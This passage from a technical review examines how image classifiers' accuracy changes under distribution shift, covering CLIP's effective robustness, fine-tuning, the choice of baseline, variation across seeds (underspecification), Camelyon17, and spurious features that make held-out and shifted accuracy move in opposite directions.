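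*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models and reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. The paper proposes that this is because a model never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6.

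CLIP's advantage is largely confined to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than comparable standard models on other kinds of shift. On the natural shifts, relative robustness also improved, except on ImageNet-V2, where CLIP was above the line but no more accurate than the standard models.

Zero-shot models can also leave the line without any training on text. Miller and colleagues gave ImageNet classifiers enlarged CIFAR-10 images and restricted their answers to classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10. These models formed a separate line on CIFAR-10.2, closer to the diagonal than the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. Two CLIP models lay between the two lines, slightly above the one for models trained on CIFAR-10.

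This suggests that part of the usual accuracy drop comes from training on CIFAR-10, which biases a model towards patterns in that data set. The zero-shot ImageNet models still lost some accuracy, although their training should not have favoured either test set. CIFAR-10.2 is therefore probably also harder for current models, even though people do about equally well on the original test set and its re-collections.

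Pretraining on the same outside data can add effective robustness on one task and none on another. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose on both ID and OOD data, but the models stayed on the line for networks trained from scratch. The same holds for FMoW, but on iWildCam the pretrained models fall on a different line.

### Fine-tuning brings models back towards the line

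In the CIFAR-10 experiments, zero-shot ImageNet models were off the line and fine-tuned ones were on it, so the robustness must disappear during fine-tuning. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The models were mostly large residual networks pretrained on ImageNet, on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, or on a Google dataset of 300 million images.

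Effective robustness generally rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then declined while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, although some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Randomly initialized networks never had significant effective robustness. The pattern held across architectures, learning rates and loss functions, and when fine-tuning changed only the last layer.

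Peak effective robustness was higher for larger models and for larger, more diverse pretraining collections. Intermediate fine-tuning on the standard ImageNet data lowered the peak by about one point. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower ID accuracy.

Andreassen and colleagues also compared which images each model got right. Mania and Sra's explanation of the line assumes that the weaker of two models is rarely right where the stronger one is wrong, and that the two distributions are close. For the models with high effective robustness, the first assumption failed but the second still held. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every standard model, but the best pretrained model at its peak classified 10% of these correctly. This supports Mania and Sra's explanation, because the models that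 left the line were the ones that made different mistakes from standard models.

Effective robustness proved difficult to keep during fine-tuning. One hypothesis was that a network loses it by forgetting its pretraining data. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the original ImageNet classes as the possible answers didn't help either, nor did changing the difficulty of the examples during training.

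The trade-off appears in the accuracies that *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports for a CLIP vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and for WiSE-FT, which combines the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The columns below for the line and effective robustness use the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, which has a slope of 0.9225 and an offset of −0.4896 on the logit scale. The values in these columns are estimates because the two papers may not use exactly the same version of the test set.

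| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Line predicts for V2 | Effective robustness on V2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 55.5 | 6.4 | 77.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.6 | 70.4 | 0.2 | 65.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 1.2 | 75.1 |

Fine-tuning removes nearly all the effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but it also makes the model 8.7 points more accurate there, so it is the better choice for a developer who expects similar shifts. On ImageNet-R, the fine-tuned model is 12 points less accurate than the zero-shot one. WiSE-FT avoids most of this loss and has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the three.

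*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that robustness decreased after fine-tuning but remained significant. This fits with Andreassen and colleagues' results because they also found that some robustness remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, two of the five natural shifts that *Interpreting CLIP* considers together.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies on six types of image, such as photographs and quick drawings. OOD robustness was lowest, at 61%, for the strategy that trained only a new final layer on the pretrained features. It was about the same for the other six strategies, and highest, at 73%, when fine-tuning changed the whole network. These figures are too large to be distances above a line, so differences in ID accuracy may explain part of the gap.

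### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the text used in training, the text descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to give matching items similar representations.

Earlier experiments had ruled out dataset size alone as the explanation, since training on random subsets of ImageNet moves a model along the line but not off it. To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one group of models to match these images with their text and another to predict the class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP models.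 Starting with CLIP's pretrained language network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

They also ran the opposite test, removing most of the text from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give robustness. They took a network pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier. The labels came from searching the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave a usable label for only 11.4% of the images. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

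Contrastive training on ImageNet images, without text, gave little or no effective robustness. Of the five candidates, only the kind of images in the training set remains. Text helps indirectly, because captions let developers use varied web images without paying people to label them. Consistent with this, *Interpreting CLIP* found that zero-shot models trained on six web-scale data sources were the most robust, whereas CLIP models trained on ImageNet images with captions were not robust.

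*CLIMP* (2026) argues that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. It replaces the transformers in a CLIP-style model with Mamba, another type of sequence network. One version averaged 35.2% accuracy over five ImageNet variants, two points more than the best transformer. But a model with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy would normally make such a gain in OOD accuracy, so only a comparison at equal ID accuracy could show that the architecture adds effective robustness.

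### How guessing raises effective robustness

Fang and colleagues also ran over a hundred experiments with different text descriptions at test time. Some wordings increased CLIP's effective robustness, but only because they substantially lowered its accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

Random guessing can raise effective robustness substantially. In the earlier ten-class example, random guesses on 17.5% of inputs put a model almost eight points above the illustrative line. If the same model guesses on half of the inputs, its ID accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and its OOD accuracy from 74.3% to 42.2%. The line predicts only 30.9% OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is 11.3 points. Its relative robustness is about −32 points. Even a model that guesses on every input, with 10% accuracy on both test sets, lies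 5 points above the line.

Guessing works equally well before and after a shift, so a model that guesses more often has less accuracy to lose. Its 11.3 points of effective robustness mean that it does better after the shift than an ordinary model with 50% ID accuracy would, but the original model is still far more accurate.

A method's effective robustness means little without its relative robustness, because a model can gain effective robustness while losing both ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers report both accuracies and show a new method on a scatter plot with other relevant models, which makes it easy to spot a model that has moved down and to the left.

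### The choice of baseline

Effective robustness also depends on how researchers fit the line. For CIFAR-10.1, the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts 80.6% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy, and 41.5% for a model with 50%. The logit line of Andreassen and colleagues, fitted to a different collection of models, predicts 79.5% and 38.4%. The choice of line can therefore change effective robustness by about one point at 90% ID accuracy and three points at 50%. For ImageNet-V2, the lines from the same two papers agree to within about 0.2 points between 68% and 82% ID accuracy, so the gains of one or two points in Taori and colleagues' study are probably not an artefact of the fit.

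A single line is sometimes the wrong baseline. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 have close to chance accuracy on ImageNet-A, because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines below and above that level.

The choice of ID data matters even more. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that ImageNet is not ID data for a model trained on web images. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, with ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models' line was mostly above the ImageNet models' line when they plotted OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below it when they used accuracy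 on held-out YFCC images instead. Each group seemed more robust when they used the other group's test set as the ID test set, because its accuracy there was low and so the line predicted low OOD accuracy.

Shi and colleagues propose using both test sets at once. On the logit scale, their baseline is a plane:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(ID accuracy 1) + w₂ × logit(ID accuracy 2) + b

Effective robustness is then a model's OOD accuracy minus the value the plane predicts. The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of models trained on a single data set. LAION is another collection of web images with text, and Shi and colleagues used 15 million images from it. In each comparison, they fitted the baseline to models trained on each data set and on mixtures of the two.

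| Comparison | Models | Baseline uses one ID test set | Baseline uses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on CIFAR-like test sets | CIFAR-10 | −1.43 | −0.76 |
| | ImageNet | 2.58 | 0.04 |

Most of the differences between groups disappear. In the comparison with LAION, R² on ImageNet-R rises from 0.216 to 0.982. Adding a second predictor can never lower R² on the models used for the fit, so this rise alone is not conclusive. Shi and colleagues therefore tested the plane on models left out of the fit. For CLIP models trained on LAION by another group, the average error in predicted OOD accuracy fell from 22.6 points to 2.6.

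These same LAION models still have 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, and WiSE-FT models that started from LAION pretraining still have 10.2 on sketches. Shi and colleagues don't draw a conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what the training distribution is for a model whose weights combine those of two others.

The method has other limits. It requires researchers to know what data every model was trained on, so they can't apply it directly to large models with private training data. The YFCC and LAION test sets were labeled automatically by matching captions to class names. It is also unclear whether a "shifted" test set is still OOD for a model trained on a broad web collection, which may contain many sketches and paintings.

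Fang and colleagues say that web data give CLIP its robustness, while Shi and colleagues say that CLIP has no gain in effective robustness. These claims are compatible because they answer different questions. Shi and colleagues ask whether CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond what its data explain, and their answer is mostly no. ImageNet accuracy still does not determine accuracy after a shift. The zero-shot CLIP model in the earlier table is about six points more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

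Effective robustness is the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy, here ImageNet accuracy, does not predict. Large values therefore limit the accuracy line to models with a common source of training data. Miller and colleagues' conjecture already covers only models trained on the ID data. Large values are not evidence of underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because CLIP and an ImageNet classifier come from different pipelines. But a developer choosing among pretrained models from several sources faces the same practical problem, because two candidates with equal held-out accuracy can differ by several points in accuracy after the shift.

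## How far models with equal held-out accuracy still differ

The underspecification claim is about a harder case than choosing between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier, because its models come from the same pipeline and differ only by chance.

### Fifty runs of one pipeline

D'Amour and colleagues test a pipeline by running it many times, changing only the seed. The resulting models have almost the same ID accuracy, so the researchers do not need to match them on it afterwards. They then run the same stress tests on every model and compare the spread of the scores with the spread in ID accuracy.

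Their image experiment uses two groups of models. The first is 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from random starting weights. The second is 30 BiT ("Big Transfer") models, larger residual networks that Google pretrained on 300 million images. All 30 start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the randomness of fine-tuning, which includes the starting values of the new final layer. The stress tests are ObjectNet and several corruptions from ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of CIFAR-10-C, at the highest severity. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

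| Test set | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation gives the clearest case of underspecification. If the ResNet-50 runs follow a normal distribution, about one in twenty scores below 15% or above 24% on the pixelated images, although all of them score about 76% on ImageNet. With 50,000 test images, sampling error would contribute only about 0.2 points to this 2.4-point spread. Differences in ID accuracy can't explain it either, because on a probit line with slope 1, a difference of 0.1 points on ImageNet corresponds to about 0.1 points on the pixelated images.

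Pretraining on a very large dataset reduces some of these spreads but not all. A standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points is a larger difference between models at 9% accuracy than at 50%, so the probit scale allows a fairer comparison. On that scale, the spread on pixelated images falls from 0.087 for ResNet-50 to 0.020 for BiT. The spread on low-contrast images is about 0.05 for both.

On brightness and ObjectNet, by contrast, accuracy is nearly as stable across runs as it is on ImageNet. A developer who needed only a ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet could train one network and trust the result to within half a percentage point.

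Individual predictions vary much more between runs than accuracy does. Two ResNet-50 runs get nearly the same number of ObjectNet images right but disagree on 50.9% of the images. Many of these disagreements may be between two wrong answers, since each network is wrong on about three-quarters of the images. On ImageNet images from the classes that ObjectNet shares, the two runs disagree on 24.5%. For BiT, the disagreement rates are 9.4% on these ImageNet images and 25.3% on ObjectNet.

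Changing the seed also samples only the models in F* that one pipeline's training can reach, and F* may contain equally accurate models that no seed would produce. So although a large spread across seeds shows that a pipeline is underspecified with respect to a stress test, a small spread doesn't show that the training data determine the model's behaviour on that test.

### Medical images and the reply from Miller and colleagues

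D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two medical tasks. In one, networks graded retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, and the stress test used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more across seeds on these photographs than on ordinary test images. In the other, networks identified skin conditions from photographs, and the stress test measured accuracy separately for patients with different skin types.

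Miller and colleagues answered the computer-vision part of this work in an appendix, because it "may at first glance disagree" with their own results. They accept that some ImageNet-C corruptions give widely scattered accuracies among models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Some CIFAR-10-C corruptions also give scattered accuracies, while other corruptions give a fairly clean line. The results for single seeds fit this, since the spread differs by a factor of eight between brightness and pixelation, which come from the same benchmark. The change in covariance that explained part of the scatter under pixel noise may also matter here, but nobody has tested it on pixelation or contrast.

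On ObjectNet, they reply that accuracy may vary more than on ImageNet but remains predictable from ImageNet accuracy across many models. Taori and colleagues' R² of 0.95 on ObjectNet supports this, as does the standard deviation of only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 in the seed experiments. However, the case for underspecification on ObjectNet rests mainly on disagreement between runs, which they don't discuss.

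Miller and colleagues also accept that the retinal images provide evidence of underspecification, but they find the dermatology evidence less clear. The tests for extra variation in the four groups of patients gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, where a p-value is the probability of seeing at least that much variation if chance alone produced it. Only the last is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and D'Amour and colleagues did not correct for running four tests. If the seeds made no real difference in any group and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and 0.03 is above the resulting threshold of 0.0125.

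These p-values are weak evidence for underspecification, but they are not good evidence against it, because accuracies measured on few patients are noisy and a test on them can easily miss a real difference between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

Miller and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear contradiction" between the two papers, because both found a strong relation between ID and OOD accuracy under some shifts and a weak one under others. They leave open when each case occurs. The journal version by D'Amour and colleagues, published in 2022, a year after this reply, still makes the underspecification claim. It also includes evidence from language processing, clinical risk prediction from health records and medical genomics, which the reply does not cover.

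### What a high R² leaves open

A high R² is easier to reach when the models tested vary widely in accuracy, so even for a shift with a strong linear trend, R² does not measure how much models with equal ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy.

The illustrative line, with slope 0.9 and offset −0.5, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale. The line then accounts for a standard deviation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in OOD accuracy, which is a variance of 0.292. An R² of 0.99 means that this is 99% of the total, so the leftover variance is

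0.292 × 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0029

and the leftover standard deviation is its square root, 0.054 probit units. The line predicts 74.3% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy, and around that point 0.054 units are equal to 1.7 percentage points. About 95% of the models with 90% ID accuracy would therefore have OOD accuracies between 71% and 78%.

Now consider only the models between 89% and 91% ID accuracy, which is closer to the choice that a developer faces. On the probit scale this band runs from 1.227 to 1.341. If the models are spread evenly over it, the standard deviation of their ID accuracies is 0.033, so the line accounts for a variance of (0.9 × 0.033)² = 0.00088. The leftover variance is still 0.0029, and R² within the band is

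0.00088 / (0.00088 + 0.0029) = 0.23

With the same scatter, R² is 0.99 over the whole collection of models and 0.23 among the candidates a developer would compare. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column gives the probability that a model with 90.5% ID accuracy is still more accurate after the shift than one with 89.5%, assuming the scatter around the line is normal and independent for each model.

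| R² over all models | Leftover spread at 90% ID accuracy (points) | R² between 89% and 91% | Better ID model is also better OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 0.995 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 5.8 | 0.03 | 58% |

Miller and colleagues conjecture that models stay within one point of the line on their best shifts, which would require a very high R². Even with an R² of 0.999, about one model in fourteen would miss the line by more than a point. Ranking runs that differ only in seed is even harder, because two runs of one pipeline typically differ by about 0.1 points of ID accuracy. With an R² of 0.99, the run with higher ID accuracy has a 53% chance of also being more accurate after the shift.

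On a test set of 2,000 images, sampling error of about one point accounts for part of the remaining spread. If the spread is 1.7 points, subtracting the variance from sampling error still leaves at least 1.4 points of real difference. Sampling error is smaller on larger test sets, so it can explain less of the spread.

A low R² can mislead in the opposite direction. ID accuracy hardly varies among the 50 ResNet-50 runs, so R² would be near zero for any shift, whether the runs differ by 0.2 points, as on ObjectNet, or by 2.4, as under pixelation. The leftover spread in percentage points measures underspecification better because it does not depend on which other models the researchers included.

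### Camelyon17

In Miller and colleagues' experiments, models with similar ID accuracy differed most in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task whose OOD test data come from a new hospital. They trained a range of standard image architectures from scratch, along with random-feature models, using several seeds. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level for two balanced classes, to about 95%.

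To test whether the seed caused this, they trained every model ten times and averaged the accuracies. If the scatter came mainly from the seed, averaging ten runs would shrink its standard deviation by a factor of about three and raise R² sharply. But R² was 0.40 for single runs and 0.39 for the averages, and the averages still covered a wide range. Most of the scatter therefore seems to come from differences between pipelines, with some architectures consistently more accurate at the new hospital than others of equal ID accuracy.

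Whether this counts as underspecification depends on whether the pipeline includes choosing the architecture. For a team that has already fixed its architecture, the result is a difference between pipelines, like the difference between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier. But most teams choose the architecture by comparing held-out scores, so the choice is part of their pipeline. Such a pipeline could return a model with 55% accuracy at the new hospital or one with 90%, and the team could not tell which from the held-out scores.

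Miller and colleagues then looked for the causes of the scatter by changing how the models were trained.

| Training procedure | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped by accuracy on a separate OOD validation set | – | 0.46 |
| From scratch, stopped by accuracy on an ID validation set | – | 0.77 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
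| With colour changes that mimic differences between hospitals | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Pretraining did not help. Colour augmentation, which randomly alters the colours of the training patches, helped most. Average OOD accuracy and R² both rose considerably. This makes sense because the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue, and the altered colours keep a network from relying on the particular shades of the training hospitals.

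The augmented models also respond differently to averaging, with R² rising from 0.77 to 0.95 when each accuracy is the average of ten runs. If averaging left the trend unchanged, seed-to-seed differences would account for about nine-tenths of the scatter around the line in single runs. So the colour changes seem to remove most of the differences between architectures and leave variation that depends on the seed, the kind D'Amour and colleagues describe. Miller and colleagues still saw large fluctuations in single runs. They also caution that all the augmented models have fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same trend.

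Stopping each run when its held-out ID accuracy peaked raised R² to 0.77 without using any information about the new hospital. Nobody has explained why. Many developers routinely stop training this way, so the experiments that trained to convergence may overstate the scatter those developers would see. But the 0.77 was computed from averages of ten runs, and a developer usually deploys a single run.

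### Near-duplicate images in the test set

The Camelyon17 OOD test set contains 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides, so they provide less information than their number suggests. Patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue, and patches from one hospital share its staining and imaging procedure. A network that does poorly on one slide can therefore misclassify thousands of patches.

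Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, using only the aeroplane and cat classes. They varied the number of original images per class and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew. With one original per class, a network's accuracy depends mostly on whether it recognizes one particular aeroplane and one particular cat, so networks of similar quality can have very different scores.

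Doing the same to the training set had much less effect. With only two original images per class, R² was still 0.89. If Camelyon17 works the same way, part of its scatter comes from the particular test set, and a second set of slides from the same hospital might rank the models differently. The simulation can't show how large that part is, and the gain from colour augmentation suggests that real differences in the models' sensitivity to staining also contribute.

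Near-duplicates between the training set and the ID test set have a different effect, as an earlier version of iWildCam shows. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, so consecutive frames often show the same animal in the same place. Version 1.0 randomly assigned photographs from the training cameras to the training and ID test sets, so frames from the same burst ended up in both. Version 2.0 splits them by date. Both versions use cameras absent from training for the OOD test.

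On version 1.0, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation between ID and OOD accuracy. The fine-tuned models had nearly equal, high ID scores but widely spread OOD scores. A network can do well on such an ID test by memorizing the training photographs, so the test no longer measures the ability to recognize animals at a new location. The training settings also differed somewhat between the two experiments, but the researchers are confident that the split was the main cause.

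When models form a vertical column on a scatter plot, the pipeline may leave their OOD behaviour undetermined, or the held-out test may be too easy to distinguish models that a better test would. A developer with only that test faces the same uncertainty either way, but a better split of the data would fix only the second problem.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of data sets

The studies discussed so far cover a few well-known shifts, so they cannot show how often a line appears. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) took a much broader sample in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They grouped 36 image data sets into ten tasks. The data sets in each task share the same classes but differ in where or how the images were made. For each task, the team fine-tuned networks on one data set and tested them on the others, which gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data.

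*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, all from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The networks covered nine architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The runs also varied in learning rate, length of training and type of augmentation. Some updated the whole network and others only the final layer, and some used all the training data while others used only 100 or 10 images per class.

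Wenzel and colleagues describe four typical patterns in the resulting scatter plots:

| Pattern | What the models do | What ID accuracy reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | ID and OOD accuracy increase together | OOD accuracy, fairly precisely |
| Vertical line | ID accuracies nearly equal, usually close to 100%, and OOD accuracies spread out | almost nothing |
| Horizontal line near zero | ID accuracies differ, but every model fails OOD | only that the model will fail |
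| No clear trend | OOD accuracy hardly correlates with ID accuracy | very little |

They report that the rising line appears on only some of the pairs and is not typical. They identify the vertical line with the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

One objection is that the held-out test in these cases is too easy. Accuracies near 100% are far apart on the probit scale but close together on an ordinary plot, where models that lie on the line can look like a vertical column. For example, under a harsher shift than before, with slope 0.9 and offset −1.5, a model with 99.0% ID accuracy would have 72% OOD accuracy, and one with 99.9% would have 90%. With a thousand test images, 99.5% and 99.7% differ by two mistakes, so a normal held-out test could not accurately place models between 99.0% and 99.9%.

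Wenzel and colleagues reply that if saturation on an easy test merely hid which networks were better, the same architectures should do best on every data set. They found instead that the ranking of the networks was largely random from one pair of data sets to another. This rules out a hidden quality common to all tasks, but not hidden differences specific to a task, because a network could be better than another at recognizing sketches and worse at recognizing animals in the dark. A harder held-out test might still reveal such differences.

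Wenzel and colleagues measured six properties of each network, including error, calibration (whether a network's confidence matches how often it is right) and resistance to adversarial examples, most of them on ID, corrupted and OOD data. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated measurements, found four. One accounts for most of the variation in ID error and also contributes strongly to OOD error. Another appears almost only in the OOD measurements. This separate OOD factor is further evidence that ID accuracy does not fix OOD accuracy, and it does not depend on the shape of any single plot.

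Measurements on artificially corrupted images were almost unrelated to this OOD factor and behaved like ID measurements, so testing a network on corrupted copies of the held-out images reveals little about how it will handle a natural shift. Accuracy on other OOD data sets from the same task was the best predictor of OOD accuracy, and it added information beyond ID accuracy. A developer who labels data from one new hospital therefore learns something about accuracy at a third hospital that the original test set can't provide.

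The conjecture of Miller and colleagues covers models trained only on ID data, and every network here was pretrained on ImageNet, so these results are not a counterexample. They do limit the use of the accuracy line in practice, because most developers now fine-tune pretrained networks. Among the measurements that need only ID data, ID error was the best single predictor of OOD error. Wenzel and colleagues recommend that developers maximize ID accuracy, since they never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose, although *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) reports that it did on Camelyon17.

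### Seeds in later work

Few recent studies repeat the full comparison, with many seeds of one pipeline, nearly equal ID accuracy and a natural shift. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) does so for speech recognition. It adapted a large language model to transcribe speech, using six seeds and 460 hours of recordings, and measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words spoken. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read-aloud books, the six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, they differed by as much as 8.57 points.

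None of the runs did badly on the ordinary test, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one over another. The 8.57 points separate the best run from the worst, and with only six runs, one unusual run could account for most of that gap. A user would still notice a difference that large in the transcripts.

In the same experiment, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* measured how unevenly errors fell on different groups of speakers, which an accuracy line does not show. The gap between accents had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall word error rate, and controlling for overall error left only 4% of its variation between seeds. For the gap between genders, the correlation was 0.004. A run's overall error, even measured after the shift, would therefore predict most of the variation in the accent gap but almost none in the gender gap.

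*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern in text models, with variance between seeds increasing under larger shifts.

Networks trained with different random seeds can vary far more in certified robustness than in accuracy. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which there is a proof that no small change can alter the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that it had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best and the worst network. For comparison, the paper cites a study of 50 ResNet-50 seeds in which ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%. Certified robustness concerns the worst case near each input, so these figures are weak evidence about natural shifts, where the differences are usually much smaller.

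The paper also cites an experiment by Jordan (2023), in which seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on another, with a correlation of 3.1%. Small differences in accuracy between seeds may therefore be mostly chance even without a shift, and picking the best of fifty runs by held-out score would gain a developer almost nothing. For certified robustness, the correlation between test sets was 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, so at least some of the differences in robustness between networks are not due to chance.

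Variation between seeds also affects claims that one method beats another. A standard significance test checks whether the difference between two trained models could come from the choice of test cases, but it does not account for how retraining either model could have changed the result. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for the variance between seeds to such a test for medical imaging, using earlier reproducibility studies to set the size of that variance. In simulations, this raised the amount of evidence needed to claim that a new model is better.

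## When higher held-out accuracy goes with lower accuracy after a shift

When models with equal ID accuracy differ in accuracy after a shift, picking the one with the best held-out score is at worst no better than picking at random. Under structural conflict, the same feature raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so picking by held-out score can be worse than random. A plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy then slopes downward.

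### A misleading background

Suppose an image classifier can go by an object's shape or by the background. Shape gives the right label 85% of the time, both before and after a shift. The background gives it 95% of the time before the shift and only 20% after. A model that goes by the background on a random share q of inputs, and by shape on the rest, has these accuracies in percent:

ID accuracy = 85 + 10q

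OOD accuracy = 85 − 65q

| Share of inputs decided by background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 20% |

Each additional point of in-distribution accuracy goes with a 6.5-point drop in out-of-distribution accuracy. A developer who selects the model with the highest held-out accuracy therefore gets one that classifies only one image in five correctly after the shift.

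When the line slopes downward, ID accuracy still determines OOD accuracy exactly, so this is not a case of underspecification. But it contradicts the practical advice drawn from accuracy-on-the-line, to pick the model with the highest ID accuracy. A developer with only ID data cannot tell which way the line slopes.

Real models also differ in how well they recognize shapes. Suppose every model relies on the background for 20% of inputs, but accuracy on shapes, s, ranges from 70% to 90%. ID accuracy is then 0.8s + 19 and OOD accuracy is 0.8s + 4. The models lie on a straight rising line, 15 points below the diagonal, even though all of them rely on the background. Whether researchers see a rising or a falling trend therefore depends on whether their models differ more in how well they recognize shapes or in how often they rely on the background.

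If models differ in both how accurately they classify shapes and how often they use the background, they can have the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy. A model that uses only shape and gets 88% of shapes right still has 88% accuracy after the shift. A model that gets 85% of shapes right and uses the background on 30% of inputs also has 88% ID accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 65.5% after the shift.

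A model with lower ID error can have higher OOD error even if the spurious feature's correlation with the target does not reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression with a spurious feature that equals the target plus noise, where the shift changes only the amount of noise. For example, let y equal x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and let x₂ equal y plus noise of variance 0.25. Predicting y from x₁ alone gives a squared error of 1 before and after the shift. The best ID predictor, 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, has an ID error of 0.2. If the noise in x₂ rises to a variance of 9, its OOD error is 0.04 + 0.64 × 9 = 5.8.

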